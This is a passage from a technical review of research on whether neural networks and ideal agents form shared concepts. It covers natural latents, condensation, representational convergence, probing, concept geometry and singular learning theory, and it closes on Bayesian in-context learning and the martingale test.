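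This rules out any simple theorem that similar predictions give similar concepts. The problem is less serious for agents who keep observing the same world. If the cable works, each output bit that matches the input doubles the odds that it works, so the doubter reaches even odds after 50 matches and about a thousand to one after 60. If the cable is broken, a single mismatch is enough to show it. The post also gives a partial fix, which constructs each agent's latent by randomly redrawing each part from its distribution given the other parts. In the cable example, the agents still disagree about which values of the latent are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. There is a general bound, but it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

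The theory also has a looser kind of natural latent, which leaves some randomness in its value. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever an approximate latent of this kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. They later updated the post announcing the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, to report a fatal flaw in the proof. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof, but it may apply to fewer situations than they had hoped.

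### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every part reveals, but most of an agent's concepts are relevant to some things and not others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of latents. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up.

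Ordinary compression aims to make the whole record as short as possible, and the result usually has to be unpacked completely before anyone can answer a single question. To limit how much information must be retrieved instead, the designer has to sort it. Facts that two answers share should be stored separately and labeled for both. If the designer stores a copy with each answer, anyone who asks both questions has to retrieve the shared facts twice.

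Suppose the robot takes a third photograph on another evening. The three photographs contain four bits: one for the kind of thing, and one for the lamp in each photograph. The table compares ways of storing this information by how many bits must be retrieved.

| Filing | One photograph | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind once, each lamp bit separately | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Each photograph whole | 2 | 4 | 6 |
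| Everything in a single record | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Filing the kind once minimizes how much the clerk has to fetch for every question. If each photograph is filed whole, the clerk fetches the kind repeatedly, and with the single record, the clerk fetches lamps that nobody asked about. The amount also depends on the tags. If the shared notebook has tags only for the second and third photographs, and the first is stored whole, the clerk has to fetch 4 units instead of 3 for the first and second together.

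In general, one latent is above another if it has all of the other's tags and more. The clerk always fetches the higher one along with the lower one, so it can help to interpret the lower one. For a set A of observations, the cost is

cost(A) = Σ H(latent | latents above it), summed over every latent with a tag in A

where H is the average information in bits. The cost can never be less than H(A), the information in the observations themselves. If it equals H(A) for every set, the condensation is perfect.

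By the agreement theorem, two perfect condensations of the same observations must match. Any latent in one, together with everything above it, determines the corresponding latent and everything above that in the other, and vice versa. Nearly perfect condensations match approximately, though information that one agent files under one concept may appear under a neighbouring concept in the other. Two librarians who both keep fetching effort close to the minimum would thus end up with much the same subject headings.

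Natural latents are the special case in which all the parts share a single latent variable. Tagging that variable as relevant to every part, and storing each part's own details separately, gives a perfect condensation. The agreement theorem then implies that any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other.

Condensation can also find structure where no natural latent exists. If each of the three photographs is cut into a table half and a wall half, the six halves have nothing in common, because the wall never shows the kind of thing and each lamp bit belongs to one evening. There is therefore no exact natural latent over all six, but there is a perfect condensation. In it, the kind of thing is stored under the three table halves, and each evening's lamp bit is stored under that evening's table and wall halves. An agent that started from these smaller pieces would find both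 *ball or orange* and *lamp on or off*, however it might have grouped them. This eases the problem of dividing up the world, although the agents still have to agree on the pieces.

### How strict the conditions are

Some information can't be filed perfectly. Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Any two of the three facts (the positions of both switches and the state of the lamp) determine the third, so retrieving one fact takes at least 1 bit, and retrieving two or all three takes at least 2. Filing each fact separately achieves this minimum for one or two facts but takes 3 bits for all three, while a single record takes 2 bits even for one fact. No filing achieves the minimum for every question, and Demski points out that in such cases even a close approximation may be impossible.

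A perfect condensation also requires every observation to reveal every latent tagged for it. A photograph of a ball may reveal the latent *ball*, but one roll of a die doesn't reveal the die's bias. The notebook story is also rather artificial. Demski observes that condensation ignores how much computation is required, and that its results depend on guests asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching everything with a matching tag. Few people have yet worked through examples to see whether the lowest-cost latents are the ones people would find meaningful.

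In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Jeremy Gillen tries a version in which the latents are strings that a program can look up. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the program should have a string for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square, and a main string that combines them. A concept in this scheme is efficient only for questions of about the right size. Producing one red pixel takes the main string, the string for the idea and the string for one particular square, which is far more information than a pixel needs. Producing all the pixels of that square takes the same three strings, which is close to the minimum.

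Gillen's version works poorly on a random sequence in which 70% of the digits are 1s. Each digit carries 0.88 bits of information on average, but no string can be shorter than one bit. The program therefore either ignores the bias or groups digits together and answers questions about single digits badly. In a repair that Gillen attributes to Eisenstat, the main string assigns probabilities to the others, and each string's length is counted as the negative logarithm of its probability. A 1 then counts as 0.51 bits and a 0 as 1.74, which averages to 0.88, and storing the bias as a concept becomes worthwhile.

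Eisenstat's own main proposal of 2026, "almost perfect condensation", relaxes the requirement that one observation reveal everything. Instead, any sufficiently large group of the observations that a latent bears on must reveal it. In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice, drawn from a large set of biased dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but all the sums that involve a particular die together reveal its bias. If the latents bear on clearly different sets of observations, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one. Without that separation, each of one agent's latents should still follow from a small group of the other's. Eisenstat hasn't yet written up these theorems in full and regards the dice example as somewhat artificial.

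Visual scenes are harder. One latent might describe a tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. An agent must be able to work out the tree's shape without seeing the branch, or the two latents get mixed up. This is easy if the tree is very large and the branch very small, but real trees have limbs, boughs and twigs of every size in between, so there is no clear gap between scales. Magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism have a similar structure, in which regions magnetised in one direction contain smaller regions magnetised in the other, at all scales. The number of observations can also be a misleading measure of how informative they are, because an agent learns less about a tree from a hundred neighbouring pixels than from a hundred scattered ones. Another of Eisenstat's proposals therefore lets the theorist specify which groups of observations are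 informative enough, for example by how widely they are spread, but it doesn't yet explain where this specification should come from.

The simplest scale-free case is a point that moves left or right at random. Two agents could each summarise its path by recording its position at a few moments and filling in the details between them. If they choose different moments, their concepts won't correspond one to one, but each agent could still estimate any position the other recorded from a few of its own. Much of the world is probably like this, so agents could translate each other's concepts by combining several of their own.

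### Do trained networks converge?

These theorems describe ideal agents. The best-known claim about actual learners is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same internal picture of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this as one reason to expect shared concepts. They also mention that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. That is good evidence about people, but weaker evidence about machines, because people have similar brains.

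A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes from it. These lists differ in length and order between networks, so researchers compare relations among inputs instead of individual numbers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between pairs of inputs in one network match those in the other, across the whole dataset. A local measure called mutual nearest neighbours finds each input's ten closest neighbours in each network and counts how many the two networks share.

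*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks score higher on many of these measures even if they have nothing in common. Part of the cause is width, the number of values *d* that represent each input. With *n* inputs, CKA between unrelated representations is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*. Depth also raises scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two networks with 30 layers each have 900 chances to match by luck. Width affects the neighbour measure much less. With 1,024 inputs, chance alone gives an overlap of about 1%.

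To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which text, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance, and repeated the entire comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They then took a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time and rescaled the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

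With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of image and caption data as the original study. The table shows how closely each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
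|---|---|---|
| CKA (whole dataset) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (whole dataset) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The networks thus increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but they don't agree on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and found the same pattern in networks trained on video. They conclude that the global trend largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

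*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that the disagreement is less about scale than about which kind of similarity is measured. After calibration, vision and language models still agree on both local neighbourhoods and the relational structure of the whole dataset, and more capable models generally agree more. Agreement weakens as the measure requires a closer match in exact geometry. Both papers find that networks share relations such as "is more like this than that", but not precise distances. These relations probably matter more than distances for shared concepts, since people can know that *dog* and *wolf* are close without putting a number on it.

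*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) cites more practical evidence of convergence, from work that translates one model's representations into another's without any matched pairs of examples. This is like lining up two unlabelled maps by the pattern of their towns, and it would fail if the two models' representations were arranged in unrelated ways. The paper accepts that larger models come to represent things more alike, but argues that this convergence amounts to less than enthusiasts assumed, because similar representations don't guarantee that the models can use what they represent.

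*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Models with similar representations didn't necessarily reason alike. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored higher than trained ones on CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are. Some of the similarity that earlier studies found must therefore come from the design of the networks, so a high CKA score alone is poor evidence of shared concepts.

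Even networks of identical design can form different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave small image classifiers different training histories, then trained them all on handwritten digits until they were about equally accurate. Their representations still differed according to their histories, and the difference lasted through 50,000 further updates. This resembles the case of "bouncy" and "tempting", in which success at the task leaves no errors that would correct the difference. But the networks were tiny, the main measure was CKA, and a task with only ten digits does little to favor one set of concepts over another. Given Zheng and colleagues' result, more varied data should reduce such differences.

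Nearly all the large networks in these comparisons learned from pictures and text that people made. People photograph dogs and balls but seldom the patch of floor between them, and they divide the scene into human concepts when they write captions. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier studies attributed convergence partly to shared training data. Two networks might agree because they learned from the same people, rather than because the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts. A better test would compare these networks with a machine that had learned only from its own sensors.

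## Do neural networks form conceptual structure without being given it?

A network trained to predict planets' positions or the next word of a text has no slot labelled *ball* or *debt*, so any concepts it has must have formed during training. Tests of behaviour couldn't settle whether the Othello networks lacked a representation of the board or only failed to use it in new tasks, and a similarity score between two networks doesn't show what either of them represents. Researchers therefore examine the networks' internals, and some have also tried to prove what a capable agent must contain.

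### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose an engineer has trained the household robot's network on video and wants to know whether it has formed the concept *ball*. The engineer can show the network a thousand pictures, half of them with a ball, and record the numbers one layer produces, called its activity. The engineer can then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activity whether a picture has a ball in it. If the probe also works on new pictures, the activity carries information about balls.

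The probe's success is limited evidence that the network has the concept *ball*. The dog is usually near a ball, so the probe may be detecting the dog instead. The information was already in the camera image, and the rest of the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned to work out the answer itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that when researchers train a probe on their own labels, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the agent, the probe or both.

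Changing the activity is a better test. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in one of Anthropic's language models. The feature became active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. That alone didn't show that it represented the bridge, so they turned up its activity, a technique called steering, to see whether the model's output would change accordingly. The robot's engineer could likewise turn up the *ball* feature while the camera shows an orange. If the robot then expects a bounce and a chase, the feature has the role in inference that the concept *ball* should have.

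Intervention is stronger evidence, for the same reason that the robot had to bounce objects itself to find out whether bouncing causes chasing. But it isn't conclusive. An intervention may produce a pattern of activity that never occurs naturally, and if the network has a second copy of the concept, switching off the first may have no effect.

Li and colleagues had used both methods on an Othello-playing network in 2022. They read the board from the network's activity, then edited the board represented there, and the network's moves changed to suit the edited board. This suggests that at least this network represented the board and used that representation to choose its moves.

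### Concepts as directions

A layer's activity is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is a direction in this space, and moving the point in that direction makes the output more about, say, animals without affecting unrelated matters. Researchers first defined these directions for concepts with a natural contrast, such as male and female. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to concepts without an opposite, such as *animal*. The paper tests it on the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes words by "is a kind of" relations.

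Their theory predicts that a specific concept consists of the general one plus a refinement at right angles to it. For example, *animal* might be (2, 0, 0), *dog* (2, 1, 0) and *bird* (2, 0, 1). Changing a dog into a bird changes only the last two numbers, so the model can change which kind of animal it represents while still representing an animal. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a solid with one at each corner.

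The measurements fitted the theory, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same right angles and solids appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so right angles are weak evidence of a hierarchy unless the comparison is careful.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the pattern to how words occur together in text. They confirmed that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other. In their fit for a small tree of organisms, each further step between two words cuts the measure of co-occurrence to about 29% of its previous value. They then proved how this shapes the vectors in word2vec, an older method that builds vectors from counts of neighbouring words.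 Apart from a component that only reflects how general a word is, the largest differences among the vectors separate the broad branches of the tree, and smaller differences separate the finer branches.

Their small tree has *organism* at the top, *animal* and *plant* below it, *bird* and *fish* under *animal*, and *flower* and *tree* under *plant*. With the fitted rate, the split between animals and plants has a strength (eigenvalue) of 2.7, and the split between birds and fish has a strength of 1.8. A model with little capacity would therefore keep the broad distinction and lose the fine one.

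Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors, using up to 5,000 fifteen-word trees for each starting word. The match was much closer than with shuffled words. Vectors built only from the fitted rate also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found. Pairing a word with the wrong parent gave clearly different angles, which partly answers the objection that the pattern appears everywhere.

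The hierarchy in Gemma is real, but a network can acquire one without any mechanism designed for hierarchies. It also shows only that the network sorts words. To show that the network uses this arrangement, for example to infer that dogs breathe because animals do, researchers would have to alter the arrangement inside the network and check whether its inferences change.

### Relations as maps

A network could store a relation as one rule that applies to every subject. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the simplest kind of rule. If *s* is the vector for a subject and *o* the vector for the answer, then

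*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

with the same matrix *W* and the same vector *b* for every subject. For "has as its capital", a single *W* and *b* would take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo.

They checked how often the rule gave the same answer as the language model, GPT-J. The rule did better than guessing throughout and predicted the model's behaviour on most relations. Simpler rules without *W* or without *b* did worse. But for the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method agreed with GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies when asked. GPT-J must store that relation in a more complicated form, so a researcher who looked only for linear rules would have wrongly concluded that it was missing.

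*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) applies linear maps to the relation "is a kind of". Park and colleagues could study only concepts that the model writes as a single token, which excluded facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and they looked only at the output vectors. The 2026 paper includes names that take several tokens and follows the hierarchy through the middle layers. Nava and Wyart cite it as evidence that a linear map can predict the general concept's representation from the specific one's.

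### Circuits that handle symbols

Suppose a text reads "cup door cup, sofa lamp sofa, ball rug". The next word should be "ball", because the third word of each group repeats the first. To see this, a reader has to focus on the words' roles and ignore their meanings.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the open model Llama3-70B infers abstract rules. They traced the ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. "Symbol abstraction heads" in the early layers replace each word with a variable for its role, based on how the words relate to one another. "Symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers predict the next variable. "Retrieval heads" in the late layers look up the word the variable stands for.

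The middle stage works the same way whether the word is "ball" or "cup". This is close to the symbol processing that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must have. But no engineer put the symbols there, so the finding is a counterexample to the view that designers have to.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied how such circuits form by training networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training. This delay resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and learns to handle new ones much later. Varied data and long training helped symbolic mechanisms form, presumably because shortcuts fail on varied data. Whether the mechanisms formed didn't depend on biases built into the architecture.

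### What competence guarantees

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations, because the world is its own best model.

Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, which the agent can see. Each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such series. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let *p* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can watch the agent's choices can then estimate *p* with an error of at most

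√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can roll a ball towards a box, and the ball goes in with a probability *p* of 0.7, which an observer doesn't know. The robot has to press one of two buttons and then roll the ball ten times. The left button wins if the ball goes in at most *k* times, and the right button wins if it goes in more often. The probability that the ball goes in at most six times is 0.35, so a competent robot presses the right button when *k* is 6. The probability that it goes in at most seven times is 0.62, so the robot presses the left button when *k* is 7. The observer can infer from this switch that *p* is about 0.7, without looking inside the robot.

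For this *p* and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent can handle goals with 50 steps, and at most 0.03 with 500. For a rare event with a *p* of 0.01, the error with 50 steps can be 0.02, twice *p*, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model, since it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

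They tried a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but their average failure rate was low. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may see only part of the world and may choose at random, provided δ is below one half. That limit makes sense, because an agent that decided every bet by coin toss would win at least half as often as the best agent while its choices revealed nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

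The theorem gives little information about concepts. The model it guarantees is a list of probabilities for moving between states, and the theorist supplies the states. The agent doesn't have to divide a state into a dog and a ball, or apply what it knows about one ball to the next. Ngo's gigantic lookup table would meet the theorem's conditions if it listed the best action for every history and every goal. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to know which of two simultaneous features causes the other. A real network can store far less than such a lookup table, which is a better reason than the theorem to expect reusable parts.

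### How training data shape a network

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a Bayesian account of why training on a given dataset produces one structure rather than another. It treats each setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis and studies how the posterior distribution over these settings changes as data accumulate.

Many settings make a network compute the same thing. If the network ignores one of its units, for example, the weights leading into that unit can have any value. Solutions with a lot of this freedom are called degenerate. They take up more of the space of weights, so they start with more of the prior. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the approximate cost of a solution after *n* examples:

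cost = *n* × loss + λ × log *n*

The loss here is an average per example. The local learning coefficient, λ, is lower for more degenerate solutions. The solution with the lower free energy gets more of the posterior, and a difference of 1 in free energy multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7. The robot traded accuracy against complexity in the same way when it compared causal networks, but here two settings of the same weights can differ in complexity.

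Suppose a network could settle on a crude rule or an exact one, with these invented figures:

| | Loss | λ | Cost after 10,000 examples | Cost after 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 0.52 | 10 | 5,292 | 52,115 |
| Exact rule | 0.50 | 60 | 5,553 | 50,691 |

At 10,000 examples the posterior overwhelmingly favours the crude rule, although that rule fits the data worse. At about 25,000 it favours the better-fitting rule instead. This may be why networks begin with simple statistics and develop symbolic circuits later. But gradient descent, which trains networks by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce the loss, need not find the weights the posterior favours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept this but argue that the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments.

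The theory also suggests a way to look for structure. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain it with a grid of 20 by 20 tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. A wall with one gap divides the grid in half. If someone nudges a magnet on the left, the left half can respond more than 25 times as strongly as the right, so an observer could infer the wall from the responses alone. The response is called a susceptibility. If *h* is the strength of the nudge, *F* the thing nudged and φ the thing measured, then

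susceptibility = rate of change of the average of φ with *h* = β × covariance of φ and *F*

where β is higher when the magnets are colder. Because of the second equality, nobody has to apply the nudge. Magnets that fluctuate together when left alone are the ones that would respond together.

For a network, the nudge is a small shift in the training data, such as slightly more legal text, and φ is a quantity tied to one part of the network. Researchers sample weights close to the trained ones and see which quantities vary together. The method is pseudo-Bayesian in the broad sense because it doesn't sample the whole posterior.

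In *Structural Inference* (ICLR 2026), Baker, Wang and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters and measured how its parts would respond to shifts towards material such as code or legal text. The main patterns in the resulting table separated attention heads that handle common runs of tokens from "induction heads", which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

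*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the approach to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 interpretable clusters of patterns. Of these, 50.8% matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The two methods work quite differently, so this overlap suggests that they partly detect the same structure. The other clusters could reflect structure that autoencoders miss, or they could be artifacts of the susceptibility method. Clusters also remained coherent when the researchers used susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

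If susceptibilities predict how data affect structure, one can use them to choose data that produce a desired structure. *Patterning* (2026) did this by weighting some training examples more than others, which sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a task about balancing parentheses, the same approach selected which of two algorithms a network learned. These experiments are better evidence for the theory than the clusters are because they intervene on the data, although the method assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions that the posterior favours.

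### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can give the correct output for every input and still have badly organised internal representations. Their best example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. They took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same picture.

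The bred and trained networks produce skulls that look identical. Since each picture shows a network's answer to every possible input, no test of behaviour could distinguish the two. Drawing each unit's activity as a picture shows how they differ internally. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's pictures are patchy and don't become symmetrical until the last layer. Changing one weight in the bred network may open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network smears the image.

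Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a gap between observation and intervention, since two representations can fit all the same observations but imply different outcomes after a change.

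Kumar and colleagues found that the trained network still looked disorganised when they checked directions other than single units and when they changed the weights in random combinations. Checking other directions matters because concepts might be directions rather than single units.

More importantly, the trained network learned only one picture and saw every pixel of it. It never had to handle anything new, so nothing penalised it for drawing the two sides separately. In Picbreeder, people repeatedly chose among variations, which favoured networks that produced sensible ones. The skull example shows that correct output doesn't guarantee good structure, but it is weak evidence about networks that have to generalise.

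Kumar and colleagues use GPT-3, from 2020, as an example of a language model without a unified concept of addition. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. A unified concept of addition wouldn't depend on the objects being added. Later models rarely make such mistakes, but as with the skull, correct output alone doesn't show that their concepts have become unified.

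### Can training avoid fracture?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which gradient descent does better. They repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, in one case shrinking a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. The method worked best at a particular depth, which varied from picture to picture.

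They scored each network by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored zero, while those pruned with their method scored above zero on all three pictures tested. The score is crude because a weight that hardly affects the picture also counts as a success. Still, the result suggests that fracture is a common but not inevitable outcome of gradient descent.

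*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) changed the search by replacing Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models. The resulting skull network had a much less fractured internal representation than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for opening the mouth or closing an eye.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and added a second network to compress the first one's activity. The first network gets a penalty for activity that is hard to compress, which pushes it towards regular patterns. They tested this on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97. With only the usual penalty on large weights, a transformer typically needed 98,000 training steps before it could solve problems it hadn't been trained on. With the fastest version of the second network, it needed 8,000. That version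 needs a reserved place for every possible input, so it couldn't work on a large domain as it stands.

Fracture also seems to cause practical problems. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built one network by hand to compute |*x*|, the size of a number without its sign, as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and trained others to compute the same function. They then retrained each network on positive numbers only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back twenty times. Afterwards, the hand-built network still handled negative numbers fairly well, while the trained ones had become much worse at them. The advantage depended on changing the slope gradually, and it disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry of |*x*|.

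The bred skull network resisted forgetting in the same way, unless the experimenters painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull. Adding spare units made the network forget more, which supports the idea that its organisation protected it. Lehman and Stanley also wrote the original paper on fracture and the work on compression, so most of the evidence that fracture does harm comes from one group.

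The evidence for large language models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies in which models represent counting, the days of the week and colours along smooth, regular curves, which suggests unified concepts. They also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when they were reworded without changing their meaning. They suggest that representations of topics with plenty of training data tend to become unified, while those of sparsely covered topics stay fractured. This fits the experiments on symbolic circuits, where networks with little variety in their training data relied on shortcuts for longer. If so, a language model could have a unified concept of counting but a fractured one of some obscure branch of law, and its average score on a broad test wouldn't reveal the difference.

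## Do neural networks update their beliefs as a Bayesian learner would?

When a language model is given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, its predictions change to fit them. This in-context learning looks like a learner shifting its belief among hypotheses about what the task is. Theory gives good reason to expect it to be nearly Bayesian, but experiments on language models have found clear departures from Bayesian updating.

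### Why training on many tasks should produce Bayesian forecasts

Suppose a bag holds coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each training sequence records fifty tosses of one coin drawn from the bag. A network trains on millions of these sequences, learning to predict each toss from the earlier ones without being given the coin's bias. Of the sequences that begin with two heads and a tail, three fifths continue with heads, because coins that favour heads produce that beginning more often. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the toss that comes next, so its best forecast after that beginning is a 3/5 chance of heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the bias would make the same forecast.

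The argument works for any collection of tasks. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, explain that if each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random, the forecast with the best average score is the posterior predictive distribution, with the task frequencies as the prior. Nobody has to calculate a posterior, because the training data already reflect it. A real network only approximates this forecast, because its size and data are limited and its training is imperfect.

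In 2021 Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models. According to *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026), they treated documents as the output of several hidden Markov models, which produce words by moving through a series of unseen states. A transformer trained on such documents could make posterior predictions. On this account, the examples in a prompt help the model infer what kind of document it is processing.

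Wakayama and Suzuki ask how close a trained network gets to the ideal. They split its average squared error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's forecast and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the error that remains even in the Bayesian forecast, because the examples don't fully determine the task. After two heads and a tail, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is 0.04. A network that forecast the observed frequency, 2/3, instead of the Bayesian 3/5 would add a Bayes gap of (2/3 − 3/5)², or about 0.004. More training could remove this gap but not the posterior variance, which only more tosses could reduce.

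For a simplified transformer, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes gap is at most of the order

*m*^(−2α/*d*) + *m*/(*pN*) + 1/*N*

Here *N* is the number of training prompts, *p* is their length, *m* is the number of features the network computes from each example, *d* is the dimension of an example, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian forecast depends on the examples. More features let the network approximate that forecast more closely, but learning them takes more data. If the inputs in use differ from those in training, the Bayes gap can grow, but the size of the shift limits how much.

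They also show that when training mixes several types of task, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially as examples arrive. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the difficulty of the task itself. In their experiments, a network with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear prediction problems, closely followed the exact Bayesian forecast. After a few examples, it did almost as well as a Bayesian learner given the task type.

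The paper's theorems show less about language models than its title implies. The split into two parts holds for any forecaster, Bayesian or not. The bound on the Bayes gap applies to a network that averages its examples and therefore ignores their order. Ordinary transformers respond to order, and the tasks behind real text are unknown.

### The martingale test

We can test whether a forecaster updates like a Bayesian even if we don't know its prior. If a Bayesian expected the next observation to raise or lower its forecast on average, it would have adjusted the forecast already. Its current forecast must therefore equal the average of the forecasts it might hold after that observation, weighted by how probable it considers each one. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale.

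After two heads and a tail, the learner with the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 3/5. If the next toss is heads, this rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, it falls to 3/6. The learner expects the first outcome with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5:

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

A gambler who thinks that tails are "due" after heads would fail a test that requires the current forecast to equal the expected next forecast. If the gambler's forecast of heads were 0.6 now, 0.5 after heads and 0.7 after tails, the expected next forecast would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58.

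But some poor learners satisfy the martingale property. A forecaster that always forecasts 0.6 satisfies it without learning anything. So does one that moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, though it gives recent tosses more weight, so its forecast depends on their order. A Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, must reach the same forecast whatever order they came in. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but not the reverse.

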